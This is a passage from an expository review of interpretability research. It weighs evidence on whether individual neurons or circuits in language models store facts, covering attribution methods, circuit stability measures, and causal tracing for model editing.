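A neuron that produced "Ottawa" only for Canada would be interesting under either definition. The routing explanation is more damaging because it implies the neurons have little to do with any particular answer. Peter Balogh argues for it in *Darkness Visible*, a study of the last MLP in GPT-2 small.

Balogh singled out 27 of this MLP's 3,072 neurons by when they are active and which words they favour:

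- Five push the prediction towards function words, such as "the" and "in".
- Ten mostly suppress wrong candidates.
- Five respond to boundaries between clauses or paragraphs.
- Seven are active on most ordinary text, and the number active at once predicts whether the MLP will help. With up to four active, the MLP on average raises the probability of the correct next word. With five or more, it lowers it.

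Balogh then scored the layer's neurons on 20 factual prompts using integrated gradients. On average, 7.3 of the 20 top-scoring neurons belonged to his set of 27, roughly 40 times the 0.18 or so expected by chance (his own figure is 36.5 times). He concedes that this exaggerates the link, because both the attribution method and his own selection favour influential neurons. The better evidence is that eight neurons each appeared among the top scorers for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, although the answers included Paris, Jupiter and "Au", the symbol for gold.

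The grammar experiments happen to support him. In GPT-2's last layer, Niu and colleagues found neurons for masculine pronouns such as "himself", including numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910, and neurons for singular verbs, including number 2173. All four are among the eight that Balogh found for nearly every fact. This overlap would be hard to explain if the neurons stored facts about Paris or Jupiter.

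#### When removal helps the answer

Zeroing the 20 top-scoring neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose by 0.3 to 24.3 points for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one. Balogh explains that these neurons push the model towards function words, so removing them makes it more likely to give the factual answer that attention has already supplied.

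This result is odd because zeroing the neurons with the highest positive scores should normally make the answer less likely. The paper doesn't state whether Balogh ranked neurons by their signed scores or by absolute value. If he used absolute value, the top 20 would include neurons that work against the answer, which Dai and colleagues' search would have rejected. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* treats positive and negative contributions separately for this reason. If he used signed scores, removing the neurons together must have had a very different effect from removing each alone.

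Balogh also doesn't describe a step that keeps only neurons found under several wordings. That step wouldn't have removed his routing neurons, which came up for almost everything, but it might have changed the other 12 or 13 neurons in each top 20.

#### Does the last MLP supply the answer at all?

Balogh also tested the roughly 3,040 neurons outside the handful he had labelled. For each of 160 factual prompts, he added up their output and checked how highly the total ranked the right word. The right word was in the top ten for only 18 prompts, mostly phrases with few plausible endings, such as "300,000 km per second". None of the 15 capitals reached the top ten, and "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for France. For five pairs of countries, he also copied the top 20 neurons' activations from one country's prompt to the other's, but the capital did not carry over in any pair. He treats this last test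 as only illustrative because it is so small.

So this layer probably doesn't store capitals, but earlier MLPs may, just as they seem to store athletes' sports in Pythia. The last layer may receive an almost complete answer.

Balogh's work is a single-author preprint on one layer of one small model. It uses text from Wikipedia, and its attribution test uses 20 prompts. Balogh leaves open whether the routing explanation applies to BERT. Existing results suggest that it doesn't, at least in the same form. If it did, unrelated facts would share most of their neurons, but Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap in BERT between facts with different relations.

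The idea that these neurons route information is also an interpretation. Balogh says his description of the layer as a program is diagnostic, not causal. Zeroing the neuron that best indicates which of the layer's two processing paths is in use changed the model's perplexity by less than 0.1%. The case that these neurons don't store facts is therefore stronger than the case that they route information.

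### Planting information and searching for it

Such disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023), Chang, Thomason and Jia avoided the problem by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 sentences that define things which became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older text. For each sentence, they:

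1. Chose 1% or 0.1% of the MLP neurons at random across all layers.
2. Trained only the output vectors of those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence.
3. Ran each search method on the altered model.
4. Calculated recall, the share of the chosen neurons that the search returned.

They compared five methods. Two of them, Hard Concrete and Slimming, come from research on shrinking networks. Both learn a mask over all the neurons at once, trying to switch off as many as possible while the model can still reproduce the sentence. The other three score each neuron by Dai and colleagues' integrated gradients, by the effect of zeroing it alone, or by its activation.

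All five search methods did far better than random selection, and the two masking methods did best. When the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons and the search could return 0.5%, Hard Concrete, one of the masking methods, recovered over 80% of the storing neurons in three of four models. Integrated gradients, the method Dai and colleagues used, did about as well as zeroing each neuron and better overall than selecting neurons by activation. Their search can therefore find stored information where it exists.

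The test is less informative about whether the neurons returned by a search hold the information. If a search returns five times as many neurons as the researchers trained, then at a recall of 80%, only 16% of the neurons returned would be ones they trained. The method also returns the same number of neurons when there is nothing to find. Chang and colleagues add that some of the trained weights may not have contributed to the memory, which would make a good search look worse than it is.

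#### Removing text the model already knew

The second benchmark used text that the models had memorised during their original training, including addresses, Bible verses and web links. The researchers zeroed 0.5% of the neurons in nearly every layer and measured the share of the text's later words that the model still predicted correctly. The table shows the change in that share, in percentage points, for the target text and for other memorised texts.

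| Search method | GPT-2 XL, target | GPT-2 XL, others | Pythia-6.9B, target | Pythia-6.9B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Zeroing each neuron | −46.1 | −4.8 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activation | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random neurons | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

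Integrated gradients removed less of the target than the masking methods did, but also did less damage elsewhere. The neurons were far more important to the target than to other texts, which the routing explanation wouldn't predict, but they weren't exclusive to the target. Removing the neurons for one address often damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and similar confusion occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the searches were imprecise or the models use the same neurons for related texts.

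Scoring each neuron by zeroing it alone didn't produce the best set to zero together, so individual effects don't reliably predict joint ones. This could help explain why removing Balogh's top 20 neurons raised the answer's probability. Removing the same number of neurons from a single layer usually damaged the target much less, so the memory seems to be spread over many layers.

These results concern fixed passages. Chang and colleagues distinguish memorising a text from knowing a fact, which a model should be able to state in different words. A neuron that helps a model reproduce a sentence might not help it produce a paraphrase.

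#### When known storage still has side effects

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, controlled from the start of training what their models memorised. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus another 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. Removing neurons found by integrated gradients was highly effective at making the models forget the random strings, but it was much less effective for ordinary stories and did more damage to the models' general ability. A fact in a natural sentence probably resembles an ordinary story more than a random string, so tests on random strings may overstate how well these searches work.

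They then controlled where memorised text was stored by letting repeated stories update only certain MLP neurons and all other stories update only the rest. Removing the neurons reserved for repeated stories still made the model worse at predicting new text, increasingly so as training went on, because the other neurons had come to depend on the reserved neurons' output. So if removing a set of neurons makes a model worse at predicting unrelated text, that is only weak evidence that those neurons don't store the memorised text.

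Ghosal and colleagues separated the two better by activating a particular set of neurons whenever a given document appeared during training. In models of up to 1.7 billion weights, removing these neurons eliminated more than half of the model's advantage on repeated stories over new ones, and left it no worse at other text than a normally trained model. Training can thus be designed to store much of a memory in known neurons, but this doesn't show that ordinary training does so.

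### Controls for a claim of storage

These experiments suggest five controls for claims that a neuron stores a fact. Removing random neurons shows whether any damage of that size would have the same effect. Testing other facts, especially ones with the same relation, exposes neurons that only raise the probability of capital cities in general. Running the search on a task that doesn't involve facts shows what else it finds. Checking whether the model's top answer changes shows whether a neuron's contribution is small or decisive. Planting information in the model shows whether the search can find stored information at all.

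| Control | Dai and colleagues | Niu and colleagues | *Darkness Visible* | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | For edits; highly active neurons for suppression | No | Only as a baseline for overlap | Yes |
| Other facts or texts | Yes | Opposite number and neutral words | Overlap only | Yes |
| Non-factual task | No | Yes | No | No |
| Changed answers | For edits only | Yes | No | Yes, word by word |
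| Planted information | No | No | No | Yes |

No study used all five. The only study in the table that planted information used memorised sentences instead of facts in varied wordings.

In a case study on Qwen3-8B, *ACE* (2025) used a stricter control than random neurons. Removing 27 high-scoring neurons whose outputs didn't favour the right word left the model 59.4% accurate, while removing 27 whose outputs did favour it was far more harmful. This shows that a neuron's output matters as well as its score. But a neuron that favours "Dublin" might do so for any question whose answer is Dublin, so the comparison doesn't show that the neuron links the city to Ireland.

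A more direct test would be to teach a model an invented capital by training only certain neurons on several wordings of the fact, then search for the fact using wordings the model hadn't seen. If the search returned those neurons for the invented capital but not for other countries' capitals, the result would distinguish a stored fact from both a memorised sentence and a general preference for capital cities.

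## Do the same units turn up again?

If a few neurons or a particular circuit hold a fact, a second search for that fact should find them again. Stability is the degree to which a search returns the same units when its prompts, samples or settings change. Researchers usually measure it with Jaccard overlap, the number of units that two results share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits of 100 edges share 60, they contain 140 distinct edges in total, so their overlap is 60/140, or 0.43.

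This measure is easy to misread. The overlap of 0.43 means that each of those circuits shares 60% of its edges with the other. The score also falls when the circuits differ in size. A circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside one of 100 has an overlap of only 0.1 with it. By chance, two random sets of 100 edges from the 32,491 in GPT-2 small would overlap by about 0.0015.

What a low overlap means depends on what changed between the searches:

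| What changed | What a low overlap could mean |
|---|---|
| Wording of the prompts | The model uses different units for different wordings |
| Sample of prompts, all of one kind | The sample is too small or the scores are too noisy |
| Settings of the search | The researcher's choices determine much of the result |
| Stage of training | The model itself has changed |

The evidence on neurons in this section concerns stored facts, but the evidence on circuits comes from tasks involving grammar, copying and comparing years. The circuit evidence shows how the search methods behave, but circuits for facts could be more stable or less stable than these.

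### Neurons for one fact in different wordings

Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that scored well under most wordings of a fact. That step is reasonable if a fact has its own neurons, but it hides how many neurons appear under one wording and not the next. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, looked at the neurons for each wording separately. They used facts from PARAREL and three models: GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. For each fact they calculated

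$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons found for at least two wordings}}{\text{neurons found for any wording}}.$$

Suppose the search returns neurons A, B and C for one wording of a fact, A, D and E for a second, and B, F and G for a third. Two of the seven neurons appear more than once, so the score is 2/7, or 0.29. A stricter score that counted only neurons found for all three wordings would be zero. The researchers chose the lenient version so that small errors in the search wouldn't make a fact look inconsistent.

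They then called a fact consistent if its score was above a fixed cut-off and inconsistent if it was below. The table shows the share of facts that three search methods all classed as inconsistent, along with the average scores under Dai and colleagues' method.

| Model | Inconsistent facts | Average score, consistent facts | Average score, inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
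| LLaMA2-7B | 55% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 77% | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The shares depend on the cut-off. When the researchers let an algorithm choose it from the data, the share under Dai and colleagues' method rose from 44% to 59% in GPT-2 but fell from 84% to 77% in LLaMA3-8B. All three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The statistical test comparing the two groups gave a p-value below one in a million, but this establishes little because the researchers had formed the groups using the score they then tested.

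Even for the facts that count as consistent, only about a fifth of the neurons turned up for more than one wording.

#### Erasing a fact through one of its wordings

Low scores could mean that the search is noisy. A fact might be stored in 50 neurons, with each search returning a different few. If so, removing the neurons found for one wording should also damage the model's answers to the other wordings, because all 50 neurons would store the same fact.

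Chen and colleagues tested this by setting the neurons' weights to zero. They scored how well the erasure worked on the wording used in the search, how well it worked on other wordings of the same fact, and how well unrelated answers survived. Higher is better on all three. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B:

| Facts | Neurons erased | Same wording | Other wordings | Unrelated answers | Rise in perplexity |
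|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | For one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | For one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | For all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | For all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing one wording's neurons had almost no effect on the other wordings. GPT-2 showed the same gap, with 0.47 for consistent facts and 0.09 for inconsistent ones. This is evidence against the idea that the search was only picking different subsets of one shared set of neurons. Erasing the neurons for every wording together did have an effect across wordings, but it doubled LLaMA3-8B's perplexity and tripled GPT-2's, so the combined set included many neurons needed for other text.

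Erasing the neurons found for a wording also had a low success rate on that same wording, about a third in LLaMA3-8B, whichever group the fact belonged to. So those neurons don't contain everything the model uses to answer it.

#### Do neurons belong to queries?

Based on these results, the researchers propose replacing the assumption that a fact has its own neurons with one they call query localisation. Under query localisation, each wording of an inconsistent fact has its own neurons, and attention selects which neurons become active. For example, "The capital of China is" might activate one set of neurons and a differently worded prompt might activate another, though both lead to "Beijing".

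To test the part about attention, they found the token positions with unusually high attention scores in each head, which they call "knowledge synapses", and suppressed or amplified those scores. Suppressing them made the neurons for the current query less active and the correct answer less likely. It had much less effect on the neurons for other wordings and on randomly chosen neurons.

This shows that the neurons depend on attention, which we'd expect of any neuron that reads information moved from an earlier word. It is weaker evidence that attention selects knowledge, because the researchers compared different neurons but did not compare these attention scores with others, and disrupting the most-attended words could well reduce whatever activity the prompt had produced. They also found that amplifying attention had less effect than suppressing it, and concluded that attention selects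 knowledge rather than storing it. But a component that stored facts and was already working at full strength would behave the same way.

Their own editing method complicates the proposal. It scores each neuron by its average across wordings minus a penalty for variation,

$$\beta_1 \mu - \beta_2 \sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the neuron's scores, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the balance. Erasing the neurons that this method chose raised the score on other wordings of inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B from 0.04 to 0.30, while perplexity rose by only 9%. So even these facts have some neurons that matter under several wordings. The model may use a mixture, with a few neurons common to many wordings and a larger number that depend on how the question is put.

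Entity cells appear to be more consistent, since most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. But these cells identify a subject rather than supply a particular fact about it.

### A conclusion that depends on stable neurons

Some research depends on a fact's neurons staying the same from one question to another. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tests whether models recall the facts they know when a question requires two of them. For example, to answer "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?", the model must get from the car to General Motors and then to Mary Barra. The researchers first found the neurons for each fact using simple questions about it, with more than five wordings per fact. They then measured how active those neurons were during the two-step question, and took low activity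 as a sign that the model had failed to recall the fact.

That reading is valid only if the same neurons express a fact in both settings. The paper states this assumption, and its later experiments depend on it. Across three models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B), the neurons were 8% to 13% less active on two-step questions. The researchers conclude that models often use shortcuts instead of recalling the facts. If neurons are specific to queries rather than facts, the same drop could mean that the model recalled the facts through other neurons, and the measurement can't distinguish between these explanations.

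The interventions give the assumption some support. Zeroing the neurons for both facts made a model fail on 64% to 92% of the two-step questions it had answered correctly, compared with 4% to 26% for random neurons. So the neurons found with simple questions also matter for two-step questions. It is less clear whether they matter because they hold these particular facts, since zeroing neurons that help with most questions would also make the model fail.

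Amplifying the neurons corrected 31% to 38% of wrong answers, and the paper therefore claims that failures of recall cause more than a third of reasoning errors. In LLaMA2-7B, amplifying them corrected 35%, but amplifying random neurons corrected 18%, so perhaps half of the effect is unrelated to the facts. A correction also doesn't establish what caused the error, because strengthening neurons that favour the right answer could fix an error that came from misreading the question.

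### Circuits from different samples of prompts

Most circuit searches score each edge on many prompts, average the scores and keep the edges with the highest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this as a sampling problem. If an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt, its average score depends on which prompts the researcher used.

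To check whether the variation came only from errors in fast approximations, they calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient-based estimate, it was often larger than the mean.

An average can still be reliable with variation of this size. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average is uncertain by about 5% with 100 prompts and 0.5% with 10,000. The problem arises when the averages are used to select which edges belong in the circuit. If the circuit is limited to 200 edges, and the 190th to 210th have nearly equal scores, a shift of a few per cent is enough to change which of them are included.

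The researchers then repeated the whole search with EAP-IG, which averages gradients between two prompts, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were Mary-and-John, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, which involves completing a range of years. None of them tests a stored fact. For one set of runs, the researchers used the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the original collection and can pick the same one more than once, so each new sample contains only about 63% of the originals. They also generated new prompts of the same kind and paraphrased existing ones.

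| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.56 | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than replacing or rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives a change of wording while individual edges fluctuate with the sample. The rows aren't fully comparable, though, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, which were too simple. Leaving that task out probably improves the last row, since the circuits for that task disagreed with the model about three-quarters of the time in the instruction-tuned Llama.

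Overlap was also lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. Instruction tuning made little difference to it.

The researchers tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. Their own average is well below 0.8. They add that overlap counts every edge equally, so a circuit could have a stable core even if its minor edges keep changing.

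### Scores that follow the activation

Some of the sampling problem has a technical remedy. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of it to the way EAP-IG weights its gradients. Suppose the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ steps. Let $a_k$ be one entry of the activation on an edge after $k$ steps, and let $g_k$ be the gradient there. EAP-IG counts every gradient equally. Their method, conductance-based EAP or CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the distance that the activation actually moves in that step:

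$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

In an invented two-step example, the activation goes from 0 to 0.1 and then to 1.0, and the gradients are 5 and 1. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change, which gives 3. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in its own step, which gives $5 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9 = 1.4$. The steep gradient applies to only a tenth of the total change, so it should get little weight.

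Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches by the exact effect of patching each one, whereas EAP-IG's score may not. Real models combine branches in more complicated ways, so the proof supports using conductance but doesn't guarantee that it ranks them correctly in practice.

The researchers tested CEAP on the same three tasks with GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit from each sample and compared all six pairs of circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, while being about equally faithful. So at least part of the instability comes from the estimator rather than the model.

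The wide variation in one circuit's faithfulness from prompt to prompt is mostly harmless. On one agreement prompt, a circuit with 31 edges had an error of 0.27 and a larger circuit had an error of about 80, where 0 is perfect. Wu and colleagues found that such extremes usually occur when the full model hardly distinguishes the two answers, because calculating the score then means dividing by a number close to zero.

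### Different templates, different circuits

Even with better scoring, the circuit found depends on how the prompt is worded. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in several templates, and identified a circuit for each prompt separately. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups that shared almost nothing, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks they visualised, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

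Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, but they averaged scores over a whole set of prompts before choosing edges. This comparison is between circuits for single prompts, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. An average over mixed templates can be stable even if it describes none of them well. For example, if half the prompts use one route and half use another, the averaged circuit will contain parts of both each time.

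Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because the number of possible templates is unlimited and a researcher can't test them all. But in their own figure several templates shared a group, so a model may have a few circuits for a task rather than one per template. In that case, testing a varied set of prompts might find most of them. There is little evidence so far on whether circuits that share no edges carry out different computations.

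They also tried the sparse code models that Gao and colleagues trained, hoping that a model with few connections would have to use the same circuit for every template. Overlap between the circuits for different templates did rise as the models became sparser. But on one of the two coding tasks, overlap between circuits for entirely different tasks rose about as much, so the sparser models may have been reusing the same parts for everything.

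None of these studies varied the template of a prompt about a stored fact and compared the resulting circuits. The results on neurons suggest that the template would matter for circuits too.

### When different edges do the same work

Two different circuits might describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task that involves no facts and hardly any meaning. The prompt contains five random words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a fifth set that mixed the bands at their natural frequencies. They ran ACDC, the algorithm that cuts edges one at a time, on three samples from each set in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

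Circuits for words in different frequency bands had different edges, but so did circuits from repeated samples of a single band. The last column of the table comes from an experiment explained below.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit that carries over to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
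| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet a circuit tested on another sample's prompts kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy.

They then took the edges found only for one band, such as rare words, added them to the edges common to all five sets, and measured how much this helped with that band and with the others. The other bands gained 81% to 97% as much as the band the edges came from, which suggests that the added edges were not very specialised. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five sets recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

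The researchers call this pattern phantom specialisation. They attribute it to redundancy: ACDC has to select among routes that can replace each other, and small differences in the prompts change which ones it selects. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. They also trained small transformers on an artificial task whose two rules use different components. Their method detected a difference in function there, so it can detect real specialisation.

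In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words transferred better to more common words (scoring 92.1%) than the other way around (71.7%). The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges needed for more common words. A researcher who had searched only with common words would have missed edges needed for rarer ones.

The practical advice for circuit searches is to run them several times and keep the edges that most runs return. This might also work for facts, but if the model can reach a fact by several routes, this filtering could remove the edges that distinguish those routes.

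### Different settings

Two competent researchers may also choose different settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this matters if circuits were used as evidence under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit is weak evidence if a second analyst with the same model and software would submit an incompatible one.

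Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the Mary-and-John circuit under 15,840 combinations of settings. They varied the search objective, replacement values, corrupted prompts, performance measure, size threshold, prompt variant and random seed, using only options from published code. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether most of it lies in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involves.

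The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%, and in 73% of pairs the two circuits led to different statements about where the behaviour was located. The most common statement, for 41% of circuits, was that the behaviour was in early layers and many components. The next most common, for 28%, was that it was in late layers and few components.

Much of this comes from differences in size. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and a 10-edge circuit entirely contained in a 10,000-edge one would have an overlap of only 0.001 with it. A small circuit may contain only the late heads that write the name, while a large one also includes the earlier components that feed them. The two statements would then describe parts of one process. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the share of pairs with different statements fell to 27.46%, compared with 42.30% for random circuits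 of the same sizes.

So the searches do recover something about the model. However, the comparison with random circuits depends on circuit size, which the two totals don't show. Up to 200 edges, the discovered circuits gave more consistent statements than the random ones at every size. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits gave more consistent statements, but only because a large random set touches nearly every component and so almost always yields the same statement.

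Agreeing on a single setting wouldn't solve the problem. Fixing the performance measure helped most, but 59% of pairs still produced different statements. The random seed, which decides which prompts the search uses, had almost no effect on the statements. Resampling can change a circuit's edges, as described above, without changing the statement, because two circuits that share few edges can both count as "late layers, few components".

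Mahale tested one model on one task and had not yet run a planned repeat on Pythia-160M.

### Do the different circuits behave alike?

Mahale considers the possibility that all these circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* would suggest, and rejects it. The argument uses Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two circuits agree about individual prompts beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

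$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of prompts on which both circuits are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of prompts by chance. If they agree on 82%, kappa is 0, and if they agree on 91%, it is 0.5.

Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.015). They tended to be right equally often but not on the same prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports agreement of 78% to 93% for all but its smallest model and takes this as support for a common mechanism.

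The two results are closer than they appear. In those larger models, the ACDC circuits were right between 88% and 96% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the circuits would still agree roughly 79% to 92% of the time, almost exactly the range reported. So the raw agreement in the copying experiment doesn't show that its circuits fail on the same prompts, and its kappa might also be close to zero.

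A low kappa doesn't show that circuits use different mechanisms. Everything outside a circuit carries activations from a corrupted prompt, which act as noise. Two circuits could use the same mechanism and still fail on different prompts because different noise reaches them.

Many of Mahale's circuits may also not work at all. The smallest, with 10 edges, make up a third of the total, and accuracy at the low end was 51%, about what guessing between two names would achieve. Circuits performing at chance will have unrelated errors whatever the model does. This can't fully explain the low kappa, which stayed below 0.05 even where accuracy reached 95%.

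The studies also differed in what they varied. In the copying experiment, the researchers kept the search method fixed and checked that most of its circuits performed well. When they switched from ACDC to EAP-IG at the same circuit size, the new circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. The claim that different circuits do the same work is therefore well supported for repeated runs of one successful method, but much less so for any two circuits that a reasonable researcher might report.

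The best remaining evidence for a common mechanism is that edges found for one band help the others. In another experiment, copying the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another made the model produce the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because once the model has computed the answer, copying the stream transfers it regardless of how the model computed it.

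A researcher could settle the question by taking only well-performing circuits from several methods and calculating kappa for each pair under the same corrupted activations. Running one circuit twice with different corrupted prompts would show how much disagreement noise alone produces.

### Training and scale

Whether a circuit keeps the same units during training is a separate question, because the model itself is changing. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed the Mary-and-John circuit and a circuit for naming the next item in a series while Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. They found that the algorithm stayed much the same while the individual components that carried it out changed.

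The roles are stable here, but the units that fill them can change. A head that copies the right name may stop doing so, and another may take over. Across model sizes, only roles can be compared, because the graphs have no edges in common. Pythia-410M has about 80,600 edges, and Pythia-1B, which has fewer layers and heads, has about 10,000. But roles are also easier to match than edges, since a researcher decides what counts as the same role. Tigges and colleagues worked with whole heads and did not test whether the changes in components affected what the circuits did.

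There is less reason to expect even this much for stored facts. A model can reuse one algorithm for every sentence about Mary and John, but it has to store the link between Ireland and Dublin separately. In Ou and colleagues' experiments, learning about more people changed most of GPT-2 small's recall circuit and made the model forget some facts. These results don't show whether the model had moved the facts it kept or only changed how it reads them.

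### A stable handle from changing parts

Someone who wants to control a model may not need the same edges each time, as long as the resulting intervention is the same. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, use circuits in this way to change behaviours such as toxicity, anger and sycophancy. Their circuits consist of sparse autoencoder features. The method has four steps:

1. Link a feature in one recorded layer to a feature in the next if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are similar.
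2. Keep the links that are more common in prompts that show the behaviour than in contrasting ones.
3. In each layer, average the directions of all the features that still have a link.
4. Add a multiple of this average to the residual stream while the model writes.

The averaging can hide a lot of instability. A feature stays in the average as long as one of its links remains, so many links can change without affecting the average. Even when the features change, the average may not change much if the old and new features point in similar directions.

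Suppose that two searches each return 10 features in a layer and share 6. The overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. If all the directions have length 1 and different features are at right angles, the cosine similarity of the two averages is 0.6. If instead any two different features have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, it becomes

$$\frac{6 + 94 \times 0.3}{10 + 90 \times 0.3} = \frac{34.2}{37} \approx 0.92.$$

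The two interventions would then be nearly the same, even though the circuits differ as much as the pair at the start of this section. Even if the circuits shared no features, the cosine would still be 0.81. So a stable vector can work well for intervening on the model, but it isn't evidence that the search found the right parts.

Saadatinia and colleagues found that steered text lost its fluency on the hardest behaviours when they dropped or reversed the requirement that linked features point in similar directions. Other ways of steering a model have proved less dependable. Wu and colleagues describe a circuit, found with one sentence, that was supposed to make the model favour plural verbs but made it favour singular ones when patched into another sentence.

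Averaging suits a behaviour such as anger, where many features push in roughly the same direction, but a single fact is harder to isolate this way. Averaging the features for "Dublin is the capital of Ireland" over many prompts would strengthen whatever they have in common, which could easily be capitals, Ireland or European cities. Changing the model's answer for Ireland but not for France depends on the small part specific to this fact, which averaging can remove.

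## Does finding the unit show where to edit?

Model editing means changing one fact that a model states while leaving the others alone, for example so that it names a country's new prime minister or stops repeating a private address. It is the main practical reason to search for the units behind a fact, since the search is supposed to show which weights to change. But experiments have found that edits often work just as well in places that no search had picked out. This casts doubt on using the search to choose where to edit, and on treating a successful edit as evidence that the search found where the fact is stored.

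### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, followed this plan with a search called causal tracing and an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject with noise. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle", it works as follows:

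1. Run the prompt normally and save the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one token and one layer, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.
4. Do this for every token and layer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

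The researchers also froze the MLPs at the subject's last token in their noisy state. Restoring the stream in a low layer then no longer helped, while restoring it in a higher layer helped almost as much as before. This suggests that the MLPs in between are essential to the low-layer effect. Meng and colleagues propose that the middle MLPs take in a vector representing the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

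The method can't locate a fact very precisely. The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added, so restoring it also restores their contributions. Researchers usually restore MLP outputs at several neighbouring layers at once.

### Writing a new fact into one MLP

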